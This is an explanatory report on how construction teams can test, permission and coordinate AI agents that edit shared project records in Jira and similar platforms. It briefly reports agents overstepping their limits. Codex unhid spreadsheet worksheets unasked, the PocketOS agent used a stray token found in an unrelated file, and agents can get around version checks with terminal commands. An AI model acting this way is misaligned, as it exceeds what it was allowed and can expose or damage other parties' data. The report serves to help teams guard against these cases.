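The main runs used models without tools, which wrote out the edited files in full. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python, scores fell by a further six points on average, and by three for GPT 5.4. Tools should help by letting a model change one line or run a short program, but these models often wrote out whole files even when they could have used code. They also had to process two to five times as much input. The tool set was basic, so the result mainly shows that adding tools doesn't by itself protect a document.

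### What the figures can tell a project today

DELEGATE-52 measures more than silent damage. Its failure categories include truncated output and syntax errors, which people would often notice when they opened the file. It also reports no scores for people making the same edits, so readers can't tell how the models compare with a human assistant.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification available by May 2026, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the five best in the paper, and below 1% on average for Python. It also says that the simple tool set used in the test does not represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. This caution about scope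 is fair, but the note has no measurements of how much those extra checks help, and Microsoft sells such systems. A buyer should ask the vendor for results with the checks switched on.

Newer models have replaced the ones in the paper, and by November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 on them. They may well do better, since GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. But the trend is not enough to predict the score of any particular later model.

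The nearest evidence comes from different tests by Wu and Wu, which include OpenAI's agent Codex in a version whose files are labelled gpt-6-sol. On 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change, but in eight of the files, all spreadsheets, it also made a hidden worksheet visible without being asked. That may be harmless, but in a workbook that four firms share, it might expose one firm's prices to the others.

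Ding and colleagues tested only formatting in Word, where agents had to work out from the rest of the document how one object should look. Claude Opus 4.6 left everything else the researchers checked unchanged in 89.6% of its files, so about one file in ten had some unrequested change. *WordEval* (2026), a test of eight agent systems on artificial Word documents, found that many struggled even with single operations and that the strongest did worse when it had to combine several. None of these results shows how often a current agent silently damages a construction project's files, so the contractor has to measure that itself.

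### A test on the project's own files

The edit-then-reverse method suits a project team because nobody has to write reference answers. The contractor should run it in a separate test space, with an account that cannot access the live project.

The team tests the agent on full-length copies of real documents, including the longest, and leaves the usual neighbouring files in the folder. Short documents without the neighbouring files would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

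**Write down what must survive.** The people who rely on a document should decide this, not the agent's operator alone. For the hospital, the list might begin like this:

| File | Content that must survive | Edit | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Every entry's number, date, decision, conditions and approver | Split the log into one file per party | Merge the files in order of entry number |
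| Door list | Every door's number, width, fire rating and formulas | Convert widths to metres | Convert widths to millimetres |
| Minutes | Every item, its owner and its deadline | Group the items by topic, and save the original order in a separate file | Restore the original order |

The edits must be reversible without loss, so the minutes need a separate file to record the original order. Laban and colleagues used the same method. An instruction such as "Make the minutes clearer" would not work, because many different texts would satisfy it and the original could not be uniquely recovered from any of them.

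The tester gives the agent each instruction in a new session, so that it cannot recall the original document. The tester should also block access to the version history, or the agent could pass by restoring the old version. Someone then has to check that the agent made the first edit, since an agent that does nothing returns the original document intact and gets a perfect score. In a sample from DELEGATE-52, models carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six steps, which probably made some of their scores too high.

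The team needs to run single round trips on fresh copies to see how often an edit goes wrong, and sequences of ten different round trips on the same copy to see how damage builds up. Saving the file after each round trip in a sequence shows where a large drop happened.

A small program can compare two versions of a document by matching entries by number and checking them field by field. Asking a language model whether the versions mean the same is much less reliable. When Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4 on versions of similar length, the model's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the researchers' own scores. Screenshots are also weak evidence. Ding and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 pictures of documents before and after a change, and it found only about a third of the altered formatting properties. People can then read a diff of the few entries the program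 flags.

The comparison program also needs to be tested. Wu and Wu tested their checker before using it on agents. They gave it correct files, unedited files, and files with the right change plus an unrelated one, and confirmed that it accepted only the correct files. The contractor can run a similar test by deleting a condition, changing a width and merging two rows by hand, then checking whether the program reports each change. If it misses any of them, a clean result is weak evidence that an agent left the document undamaged.

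**The team should set the pass mark before the first run.** The mark of 98 from DELEGATE-52 is too loose for a decision log. Suppose the log has 120 entries with five fields each, or 600 fields. The agent loses one entry, drops a condition from another and changes an amount in a third. It has damaged seven fields, so 98.8% are intact and the log passes, despite three errors that could each lead to a claim. For content like this, the mark should be zero losses, with some tolerance for changes in spacing or fonts. The team should look at the worst run as well as the average, because an average can hide rare, large failures.

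The number of runs limits what a clean result can prove. If the true failure rate is 14% per round trip, 20 independent round trips will all come back clean about 5% of the time. Twenty clean round trips therefore rule out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes about 60 clean round trips, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. The hospital project could reach 60 by testing ten pairs of edits on each of six documents, though six documents are less varied than a year of real work. Checks on live edits, with their own sample sizes, have to continue after the test.

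An agent that fails the test may still be usable for a narrower task. If it damages old entries while adding new ones, the contractor can replace the tool that rewrites the page with one that only appends an entry. The agent then can't alter the older text through that tool, and the team can rerun the test.

The operator should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new model, a new tool or revised standing instructions, because each can alter the results. A vendor can switch the model behind its product on a date the operator didn't choose, so the contract should require notice. Using the same files and edits each time makes the results comparable.

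### Documents that depend on each other

The round-trip test cannot detect an incomplete edit. If the agent changes a delivery date on the board but not in the schedule, it can follow the reverse instruction by changing the board back. Everything then matches the original, so the test finds no damage.

One task in Wu and Wu shows the same failure inside a single document. The agent had to change a rule so that a flight 15 minutes late counted as delayed. It changed the rule, but the summary and the timeline still listed a flight 15 minutes late as on time. Their 50 hardest tasks each involve a linked workbook, slide deck and text document. None of the three products they tested, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, passed any of these tasks, although the products nearly always delivered files that opened.

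That zero should be interpreted cautiously because a task failed if any one check failed, and people have not yet validated the checker. In one task of medium difficulty, the checker rejected a chart because the agent used the exact approved figure and the reference answer used a rounded one. The 50 tasks also share only four sets of source material. Still, partial scores for the requested content averaged between 35 and 44 out of 100, so strict marking alone doesn't explain the result. WorkBuddy did succeed on a smaller job, applying one corrected electricity total to a workbook, a chart and the written conclusions without disturbing anything else that the checker covered.

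It can help to map how the parts of a document depend on each other. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a document into sections, paragraphs, tables and figures and records the links between them. Some links are explicit, such as "see Figure 3". To find the others, a language model judges whether one passage would still make sense without another. Before each edit, the system gives the editing model the target passage, the passages it relies on and those that rely on it. Afterwards, the system checks that references still point to something that exists and that terms are still consistent, and updates the map.

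Across six models, from Claude 4.5 and the GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 generations, the average consistency score rose from 56% without the map to 76% with it. In the comparison runs, the model saw the whole document but changed only the targeted section, which may account for part of the gap. Wang and colleagues also compiled the cases used to test their own system. The test covered only links within one document, but a hospital's board, schedule and order list are separate files, often on separate platforms.

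For those, the team can draw up a small map by hand and test against it. One test instruction might be "the air-handling units will arrive two weeks late, update the project records". The expected result has two lists:

- **Must change:** the delivery task on the board, the delivery date in the current schedule, and the supplier's line in the order list.
- **Must stay the same:** the minutes of earlier meetings, the baseline, and the delivery dates of all other equipment.

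The second list matters because an agent told to make everything consistent may also "correct" the old minutes, which rightly record what people believed at the time. A program can check both lists after each trial, but it will miss any dependency that nobody put on the map, such as a crane the contractor booked by phone for the original delivery date.

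## Giving the agent its own identity and limited permissions

People can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes by testing it on copies of the project. On the live project, the agent's permissions limit which records a mistake can reach, and the name on each edit helps people trace the mistake afterwards. The permissions and the name both depend on how the agent signs in.

An agent can use a person's access to a platform. The person approves the connection, and the platform issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent program sends with each request in place of a password. In a version Atlassian built for companies, an employee signs in to an AI program such as Claude through the employer's usual sign-in service. The program passes a short-lived proof of that sign-in to Atlassian, which checks it and returns a token that lets the agent act on the employee's behalf, with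 the employee's permissions.

Alternatively, an administrator can give the agent its own account, with a separate name, token and permissions. Companies have long created such accounts, called service accounts, for programs that copy data between systems. Atlassian's MCP server accepts both arrangements. An agent can connect to it with a user's consent, a user's personal token or a service account's key, according to *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration* by Scalekit, a company that sells sign-in software.

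### One edit in Jira

Suppose the contractor's site manager asks Rovo to change a task's story points, a rough estimate of effort, from 5 to 3. Entry AUTO-2432 in Atlassian's public issue tracker, *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue, the change history shows*, describes the same edit. The user types the instruction in the agent's panel, the agent proposes the change, and the user clicks "Accept". The field changes to 3, but the history names only the user, exactly as if the user had typed the new number. This happens even with custom agents that have their own names.

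The person who filed the issue accepts that the agent works with the user's permissions and asks only for a different history entry. The first two rows below are based on the issue, and the third shows the entry a plain service account would leave.

| How the agent signs in | What the history says |
|---|---|
| With the site manager's access | Site manager updated Story Points from 5 to 3 |
| With its own identity, linked to the person | Rovo Agent updated Story Points from 5 to 3 on behalf of site manager |
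| With a service account and no link to a person | Board agent updated Story Points from 5 to 3 |

Only the second entry gives full attribution. The first hides the agent, and the third hides the person who gave the instruction.

Automation rules, which run a series of steps when something happens in Jira, can add yet another name to a task's history. A Jira user asked about this in *Does JIRA store ROVO as a User in the History?* (Freeman, 2026). Another user, Rebekka Heilmann, replied that edits from Rovo's chat carry the current user's name, while edits from a rule carry the name of the account the rule runs under. AUTO-2432 is consistent with Atlassian's statement that agents' updates appear in a task's history, since the update does appear, but under a person's name.

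On 31 July 2026 the issue showed no fix and no workaround. A month later MPUG still described agents' updates as identical to human ones. Atlassian has been working on a remedy. Its *What's New in Rovo Agents* for April and May announced an early-access trial of agent accounts for selected customers. In *The ultimate TEAM '26 Rovo announcement overview (and more)*, Heilmann (2026) explained that customers would choose for each agent whether it used the permissions of the user who invoked it or its own account, and that Jira would log its actions under that account.

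In October, Atlassian (2026) announced its Agentic Multiplayer Protocol, which gives every agent a profile and an owner. Agents can still "Run as User" or use a service account. In the announcement, Atlassian promises a full audit trail but doesn't say which customers have the feature or what a task's history shows after an agent runs as a user. A project team can check the history by having an agent change one unimportant field as a user and then reading the entry.

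In *‘The accountability is with Mike’* (Ang, 2026), Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, says that a history should not attribute an edit to Codex, because a person used Codex to make it. He is right that the person should answer for the edit, but the people correcting an error also need to know that an agent was involved. They can simply correct a date that the site manager mistyped, but if an agent confused delivery with installation, they should check everything else it changed in the same run. Cannon-Brookes's own phrase for such an edit, "ChatGPT on behalf of Mike", names both the agent and the person.

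### Marking edits by hand

Until the platform names the agent, people can mark the agent's work themselves. MPUG suggests a label, a custom field or a prefix on comments. In its guideline, Heilmann's organisation asks users to mark Rovo's content with a robot emoji or the word "Rovo" in brackets.

These markers take little effort to add, but they fail when somebody forgets one. Suppose the hospital's board has 500 changes in a month, 150 of them by the agent. If people mark 90% of the agent's changes, the other 15 are mixed in with the 350 that people made by hand, so a missing marker doesn't prove that a person made the edit. Nobody can find the 15 from the change history, because it shows the same name for the agent's edits and the person's. The contractor would have to compare the board with its own agent traces, which the other three firms can't see.

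A label also applies to the whole task. If the agent changes the story points and a planner later changes the date, the label doesn't show who made which change. The contractor can instruct the agent to add a comment after every edit, giving the old value, the new value and who requested it. This is more dependable than people's memory, though the agent may still leave a comment out.

### How other platforms name the agent

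Linear, a task tracker for software teams, creates a dedicated user for each agent that a company installs. Senthil Nathan explains in *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* that this user has its own token. The agent's developer requests scopes, the kinds of action the token allows, and the person installing the agent chooses which teams' work it can access. Linear marks agents with a badge, in line with the principle in its *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* that an agent should always disclose what it is.

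Linear also keeps a person responsible for each task that an agent works on. The task is assigned to that person, and the agent appears beside them as the delegate. Senthil Nathan writes that before Linear introduced this, an agent might have dozens of tasks assigned to it, and a colleague who disagreed with its work couldn't tell whom to ask. Atlassian lets an agent be the assignee in Jira, so a team using Jira should name the responsible person in another field.

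The human assignee in Linear may not be the person who requested an edit, because anyone with access to the teams chosen at installation can give the agent work, according to Linear's *Agent platform*. Linear sends the agent's program the name of whoever triggered each session, so the operator can look up that name later if it keeps the data.

Notion uses both arrangements. Its built-in assistant acts as the user, while its custom agents have their own identities. In the February 2026 beta, a custom agent inherited no access from its creator or its users. To let an agent edit a page, the creator needed full access to that page. The agent then appeared in the page's share menu, as a person would, and the page's owner could remove it there without needing access to the agent. In a project like the hospital extension, this would let the designer remove the contractor's agent from a page the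 designer owns without waiting for the contractor.

Microsoft Entra, a service that companies use to manage accounts and sign-ins, can record both an agent and the person it acts for. It gives agents a separate type of identity and marks them in the logs. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber examined a staged case in which an agent sent an email on his behalf. One log entry held the agent's identifier and his own address in separate fields. The identifier was a 36-character string, so a colleague glancing at the entry could not tell which agent had sent the email. Graeber found the agent's name, "Agent001", by checking a second log.

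| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | Name on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Rovo in chat, July 2026 | The user's | The user |
| Rovo in an automation rule | Those of the person who connected Rovo to the rule | The account that the rule runs under |
| Linear agent | The agent's own | The agent, on a task with a human assignee |
| Notion custom agent, February 2026 | The agent's own | The agent, in the audit log |
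| Entra agent acting for a user | Only those that both have | The agent and the user |

### Forty projects on one login

Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the permissions its task requires. An agent that borrows a user's access usually violates it. MPUG gives the example of a manager who has permission to edit forty projects and therefore lends an agent edit rights on all forty. Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* says that an agent in use can't do anything its user can't, but that limit would still let this manager's agent edit all forty projects.

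Suppose the contractor's site manager has such a login and tells the agent to close the question about ceiling heights. The search returns a similar question from a school the contractor is also building, and the agent closes that one. If the agent had an account for only the hospital project, the search would not return the school's question.

People with broad permissions generally use them slowly, in one project at a time, but an agent can apply a wrong assumption across many projects before anyone checks its work. In a reply to Vecchiato (2026), in *Team'26 Recap Serie*, an administrator made this case for agent accounts. He argued that giving all of a user's permissions to something that might run unattended is risky in a large organisation, and that companies already restrict the tokens of more predictable programs.

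A platform can also combine the two sets of permissions. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take and *A* the set the administrator allows the agent, the agent may take only the actions in both sets, their intersection *U* ∩ *A*. The contractor's agent would then have different permissions depending on who used it:

| Who asks | Their own permissions | Agent with borrowed access | Agent with its own account | Agent with the intersection |
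|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site manager | Edit and delete in 40 projects | Edit and delete in 40 projects | Edit in the hospital project | Edit in the hospital project |
| Trainee | Read the hospital project | Read the hospital project | Edit in the hospital project | Read the hospital project |

The trainee's row shows a risk of giving the agent a separate account. The trainee could use the agent to change records that the trainee's own login can't change, a risk Notion's permissions page warns about. Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and the user hold prevents this, and also keeps it out of the site manager's other 39 projects.

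Graeber reports that when an agent acts for a user, Entra allows only what both the agent's and the user's permissions cover, and that Microsoft bars agents from most of the dangerous permissions. Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* describes a similar limit for the company's data platform. An administrator can let agents read everywhere but write only to a test database, and can bar them from administrative roles. The limit can reduce what the user's login allows but never extend it. However, it applies only to sessions that Snowflake recognises as an agent's, and outside agents have to identify themselves. An agent that signed in like an ordinary user would presumably avoid the limit.

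Atlassian announced controls in Jira over which agents may work in a space and what they may see. ITPro reported in September that these would reach paying customers in the coming months.

### When an automation rule used the wrong permissions

A team may think it has this protection when it doesn't. The issue known as AUTO-2337, Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, describes such a case:

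1. A tester restricted a Confluence page so that a certain user could not open it.
2. The tester created a Rovo agent that could search the space containing the page.
3. An automation rule ran the agent and posted its answer as a comment. The tester set the rule to act as "User who triggered the rule".
4. The user without access triggered the rule, and the comment contained a link to the restricted page.

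Confluence blocked the page when the user clicked the link, so only the link leaked. When the same user asked the same agent in chat, the restricted page didn't appear. The tester inferred that the setting applied to the actions in Jira but not to the agent's search in Confluence.

Atlassian replied that this was intended. Rules can run when no user is present, so the agent always works with the permissions of the person who connected Rovo to the rule. Atlassian turned the bug report into a feature request and said agent accounts would come soon. The rule had never applied the intersection, although the setting's name could easily suggest that it did.

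An agent's summary could reveal information that a link to the source would not. Zimmerman (2026), in *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows*, gave the example of a rule that searches with one person's broad access and posts its findings where others can read them. Wallace Chen, an Atlassian employee, agreed that this was a risk and recommended an agent account with access to limited sources. Another administrator suggested showing each reader only the parts they were allowed to see. Chen replied that Jira and Confluence store a comment as fixed text and check only whether a reader may open the item that contains it.

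Because of this, even a correctly applied intersection can leak information in a shared project. The site manager is allowed to read the contractor's cost forecast and write to the shared board. An agent working for the site manager can do both, so it could copy a figure from the forecast into a comment that the client reads. Cannon-Brookes gave Ang a similar example, in which an employee sends out a chart built from internal documents.

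The contractor should therefore limit what the agent can read according to who will see what it writes. An agent that writes to the hospital's shared space should read only material that all four firms may see. If the contractor also wants an agent to analyse its costs, it can set up a second one that can't write to the shared space.

### Setting the agent's permissions

For the agent that updates the hospital's board from the minutes, the parties might agree on these permissions:

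| Record | Read | Create | Edit | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task board | Yes | Yes | Dates and status | No |
| Decision log | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minutes and drawings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Baseline | Yes | No | No | No |
| User accounts and permissions | No | No | No | No |

The right to create needs to be separate from the rights to edit and delete, because editing and deleting can both destroy existing content. Withholding only the right to delete does not protect that content, since an agent that is allowed to edit a field can also empty it. The rule in the last row prevents the agent from giving itself more access. Linear applies this rule to all agents by denying them administrative functions.

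Platforms don't always offer such fine distinctions. Heilmann's overview lists controls for each read, write and delete tool on Atlassian's MCP server, but the contractor still needs a tool that only appends entries to the decision log. Atlassian's governance page also suggests setting limits in the agent's instructions. That is weaker protection than withholding a tool, because the model can fail to follow an instruction.

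**Stray credentials** can let an agent bypass these limits. Permissions belong to a token, so an agent that finds a second token can also use that token's permissions, as the PocketOS agent did with one it found in an unrelated file. The contractor should run the agent in an environment that holds only the agent's own token. Before giving the agent access to a folder, someone should search it for passwords and keys. They should cancel any they find as well as deleting the file, because another copy may exist elsewhere.

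**An expiry date** limits how long a forgotten token can be used. In its release notes for late June, Atlassian (2026) listed as "coming soon" keys that last at most a year and let an administrator grant the rights to view, write and delete separately. A year is too long for the hospital project, because the agent's work will change between design and construction. With a three-month limit, somebody would have to confirm four times a year that the agent still needs each permission. However, the agent would stop working if nobody renewed the token in time.

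**A named owner** should be responsible for that renewal, approve any change to the permissions and switch the agent off when something goes wrong. Notion stops a custom agent after seven days without an owner, so an agent can't run for months after its owner leaves. Atlassian's directory names an agent's creator by default but can show a team instead. On a project with several firms, the supplier may not know whom to phone in a team, so the parties should list one person and a deputy.

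The account's name should show which firm runs the agent and what the agent does, for example "Contractor minutes agent". Personal names can cause confusion. In Linear, an agent named Charlie gets the username "Charlie1" if a colleague has the same name.

### Choosing between borrowed access and a separate account

Borrowed access is simple to set up because the administrator doesn't have to create an account or grant anyone new rights. If the site manager loses access to a page, an agent using the site manager's permissions loses it too. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes this arrangement as straightforward when one person talks to one assistant, but says it is no longer obvious whose access the agent should use in Claude Tag, a product that puts Claude in a channel shared by many people.

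This simple setup gives the agent broad permissions and, at least in Jira as of July 2026, makes its edits indistinguishable from the user's own. Stopping the agent can also be awkward if it shares a token with other programs, because cancelling the token stops them too. An administrator can avoid this if the agent has its own token for the site manager's account.

If the agent has its own account, an administrator can suspend the agent while the site manager keeps working. The account can also be limited to one project, and its name appears on the agent's edits. But somebody has to maintain another set of permissions, which an administrator in Zimmerman's discussion expected to become unwieldy in organisations with hundreds of agents and automations. Heilmann also noted that the administrator of a space might remove an agent without knowing that another team's workflow depended on it.

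To save work, an organisation may let several agents share one service account, but this loses most of the benefit of giving each agent its own identity. *Securing the agentic enterprise*, by the identity software vendor Okta, describes a database log that records only the shared account, not the person or agent behind a query. Revoking that account's access also stops every other workflow that uses it.

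These arguments come from vendors and administrators, who give no figures on how often either arrangement led to damage. A project can still weigh the differences in attribution and reach, because they follow from how the accounts work. Borrowed access is reasonable if the agent acts only when one person asks, that person checks each result, and the history names the agent. A separate account is worth the extra administration for an agent that runs unattended or writes to records that other firms rely on.

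The hospital's agent therefore needs its own account, limited to this project and, if the platform allows it, to actions the user instructing it is also permitted to take. If the contractor can't get an agent account in Jira yet, it can connect an outside agent through the MCP server with a service account's key. The history should then show that account's name but may not show who gave the instruction. Until the history shows both, the contractor should let only the site manager and one deputy instruct the agent, and have the agent add a comment to each task it changes, naming the person who asked for the change.

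## Preventing people and agents from overwriting each other

An agent with its own account and narrow permissions can still erase a colleague's work if both edit the same record at about the same time. Suppose the hospital project keeps a contingency register, which shows that 200,000 of the reserve for unforeseen costs is left.

1. The contractor's agent reads the balance.
2. The client's project manager deducts 50,000 for extra fireproofing and saves 150,000.
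3. The agent deducts 30,000 for a design change from the figure it read earlier, and saves 170,000.

The correct balance is 120,000. The agent's save replaced the manager's, so the balance in the register still includes 50,000 that the project has already spent. Database engineers call this a lost update. The agent had permission to edit the balance and its arithmetic was correct, so there was no error message.

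Two edits can also be wrong together without touching the same item, a problem database engineers call write skew. Suppose a building site has two tower cranes, and one must stay until the roof is on. The contractor's logistics agent and cost agent both see two cranes on the equipment list. The logistics agent then releases crane 1, and the cost agent releases crane 2. Either edit would have been fine alone, but together they leave the site with no crane.

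### Why the delay matters

People and ordinary programs cause both problems too, but a program that copies a number between systems writes it within milliseconds of reading it. An agent can take minutes, because its model generates text between the read and the write. The value also stays in the text that the model works from, as *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the model keeps using it until something makes the agent read again.

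If other people change the register at random, three times an hour on average, the chance of a change during a delay of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−3*t*), or about 0.8% for ten seconds and 22% for five minutes. Agents also tend to read widely. If an agent reads the whole project space, where the four parties make 30 changes an hour, the chance that something it has read will change within five minutes is about 92%. Most of those changes won't matter to its edit, so a check that reacts to all of them will raise many false alarms.

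Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, counted how often an agent saved work based on a value that another agent had changed since the first agent read it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no safeguards, this happened in none of 100 sessions of one workflow, 33 of 100 of another and all 100 of a third. Khan designed the workflows to produce such differences. In a less contrived test, based on public templates for agent systems, it happened in 90 of 100 sessions where three agents shared a workspace, and in none of 500 sessions where they shared no editable data.

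Khan also searched 600 public logs of other agent systems and found no cases, but few of those logs involved agents reading and then changing shared data. The risk therefore seems to depend mostly on how people arrange the work. A project where agents and people edit the same registers resembles the template with 90 cases. Not all of those cases would do harm, because rereading the data would not always have changed the agent's decision. Khan also reproduced the problem in real software, causing a silent lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow with its own test.

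### Sending the deduction instead of the balance

For a running total, the team can often prevent lost updates by changing the agent's tool. The tool can deduct 30,000 instead of setting the balance to 170,000, a figure that depends on the agent's old reading. The platform then reads the balance, subtracts and saves in one uninterrupted step, so the two deductions give 120,000 in either order.

However, repeated requests become a risk. If the connection drops and the agent resends the deduction, the platform may subtract 30,000 twice, whereas setting the balance to the same figure twice is harmless. Each request therefore needs its own reference number so that the platform can ignore duplicates. The platform also has to check the limit as it saves each deduction. Otherwise, two agents that both see a balance of 200,000 could each deduct 120,000.

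### Locks

A lock reserves a record for one writer at a time:

1. The agent asks for the lock before it reads the balance.
2. The platform grants it, and the project manager has to wait.
3. The agent reads 200,000, saves 170,000 and releases the lock.
4. The manager opens the register, sees 170,000, deducts 50,000 and saves 120,000.

To prevent write skew, the lock has to cover everything the decision depends on. Locking crane 1 doesn't stop another agent from releasing crane 2, so each agent would have to lock the whole equipment list before counting the cranes.

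Locks make people wait. Zeng and Zhong's video editor lets only the agent save until its run ends or pauses, and blocks manual edits and undo in the meantime. One person cutting a film may accept that, but four firms can't stop using a register for several minutes whenever the contractor's agent runs. A lock also needs an expiry time in case the agent crashes. If the lock expires while the agent is still working, the agent can overwrite somebody else's save, so the platform also needs a version check.

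Many systems let several users share a lock for reading but require an exclusive lock for writing. If the agent and the manager both hold the shared lock and both want to write, they can end up in a deadlock, each waiting indefinitely for the other to release it. The system then has to cancel one of the two operations and make it start again.

Lyu and colleagues measured how often this happens to agents. They took five tasks from a simulated office, with email, calendars, customer records and project management, and five repair tasks on a live computer cluster. They paired each task with a second one written to interfere with it, and ran two agents on each pair ten times under each method. A run passed if the result matched what the agents would have left by working one after the other, in either order. Without coordination, only 13% of runs passed, though the rate would be higher in ordinary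 work because these pairs were designed to conflict.

With locks, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average. They read a lot at the start, so they already held many shared locks when they tried to write. Restarting the cancelled agents took almost all the time that working in parallel had saved.

Khan's locks prevented every stale reading in the three workflows. They added little or no cost in two workflows but raised the cost per session in the third by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locks are therefore expensive only on records that many people want at the same moment.

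### Version checks

With a version check, everybody can read and work at once, and the platform looks for a conflict only when somebody saves:

1. The agent reads the balance of 200,000 and the register's version number, 7.
2. The manager saves 150,000, and the platform raises the version to 8.
3. The agent tries to save 170,000 and states that it worked from version 7.
4. The platform refuses, and returns the current balance and version.
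5. The agent deducts 30,000 from 150,000 and saves 120,000.

This prevents the lost update. It doesn't protect the cranes if the platform checks only the item the agent is saving, because nobody changed crane 1 after the logistics agent read it. The check would have to include every item the agent read, or the whole list would need a single version number. But then a harmless correction to a forklift's description would also block the release of a crane.

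In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built, called STORM, that keeps a version counter for each file. When an agent tries to save a file, STORM rejects the save if that file, or any other file the agent has read, has changed since the agent read it. STORM then returns the file's current content, a diff, and a list of the other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

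The researchers tested STORM on 16 Python projects with their working code removed. A manager agent divided the missing code among up to four other agents. The scores below are the average percentage of each project's tests that passed.

| Model | One agent | Several agents, separate copies merged later | Several agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
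| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

STORM beat separate copies with every model, but a single agent beat STORM with two of the three models. The single agent was also much cheaper. With Sonnet, it cost $66 for all 16 projects, compared with $212 for separate copies and $292 for STORM. On the share of all tests passed, which gives large projects more weight, STORM came first with every model.

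The version checks explain only part of the gain. STORM's agents also wrote a one-line comment above each edit, giving their name and the edit's purpose. Without these comments, the Sonnet score fell to 70.9, so the comments account for 11.6 of the 18.7 points by which STORM beat separate copies. A register can provide similar help with a column that records the reason for each change.

Some failures happened even though every save passed the check. In nearly all failed runs, agents had edited files outside their task, or several agents had made accepted edits to the same file. Each edit was based on current files, but the edits didn't work together. STORM also refused some harmless edits because it treated two agents working on different parts of one file as a conflict. An agent could also bypass the check by changing a file with a terminal command, which STORM could detect only afterwards.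 On a project platform, a spreadsheet import or a synchronisation script might bypass a check in the same way.

The mechanism also works for registers, but the scores don't apply to them, because programmers can run tests that fail when two edits clash, while a register showing 170,000 looks as valid as one showing 120,000. Registers have one advantage, since a platform can keep a version number for each row, which avoids many of the false refusals.

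### Stale readings that pass the check

Some databases let each operation work from a snapshot, so that everything it reads comes from the same moment, but this alone doesn't prevent conflicts between agents. Khan used a program that searches possible sequences of events and found a failure with only two agents and one value. One agent reads the value correctly, another changes it, and the first then saves work based on its old reading.

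Snapshot isolation, a standard database method, adds a check when an operation saves. In the version Khan tested, the check ran only if the agent wrote something. In three of 100 sessions, an agent read a ticket, somebody rewrote it, and the agent then passed its decision to another agent. The first agent had written nothing itself, so no check ran. The hospital project could have the same gap. If an agent reads the contingency register and tells the site manager in a chat that 200,000 is left, the manager may commit money that another firm has already spent.

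Khan's safeguards come with machine-checked proofs that the software meets its formal definitions under stated assumptions. The proofs don't show how often agents cause such errors or how much harm results.

### What a refusal costs

When a version check rejects an agent's save, the agent has to redo some of its work. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, this happened an average of 0.95 times per run, and the agent restarted its whole task each time. These runs took longer than runs in which the agents took turns, and used 1.83 times as many text tokens.

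Khan measured a much smaller overhead. Token use rose by about 8% in one workflow and by too little to detect in the other two. When Khan increased the competition for the same data, each refusal led to about one repeated generation, and the overhead stayed below 15% until the system refused roughly one operation in seven. The number of collisions could explain the difference between the studies. A version check adds little overhead on a register that people edit a few times a day, but a lot where several agents keep changing the same row.

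A project team can test in a few minutes whether its platform checks versions. Someone opens the same row in two browser windows, changes it in both, and saves one after the other. If the second save goes through without a warning, the platform has no version check there. The team should repeat the test with the agent's own tool, because a platform can protect edits made on screen but not those made by programs, as Railway did with its delayed deletion.

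If there is no check, the operator can still shorten the time between reading and saving by having the agent work out its change first, then reread the balance and save at once. In the earlier example, cutting this delay from five minutes to ten seconds reduces the chance of a collision from 22% to under 1%.

### Telling the agent what has changed

Locks and version checks can't tell whether a change matters to the agent's task. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent to leave that judgement to the agent's model. Their main example has an equivalent in the hospital's door list. One agent is correcting a wrong fire rating throughout the list, while another is adding door 12A as a copy of door 12:

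1. The correcting agent lists every door with the wrong rating. Door 12A doesn't exist yet.
2. The other agent reads door 12, which still has the wrong rating, and creates door 12A from it.
3. The correcting agent repairs door 12 and the other doors on its list.

Both agents report success, but door 12A keeps the wrong rating. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the rating would have been right. Dividing the doors between them would not have helped, because they never wrote to the same row.

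CoAgent puts the agents in order when they start but lets them work at the same time. When an agent changes something that an agent later in the order has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. The later agent then decides whether the change affects its work and corrects only the affected parts, which here would be one field of door 12A. If two writes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

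The table compares the methods on all ten pairs of tasks and on the researchers' original version of this example, which involved faulty software on a computer cluster.

| Method | Average speed (taking turns = 1) | Time in the example | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 1 | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Correct |
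| Version checks, restarting after a refusal | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Correct |

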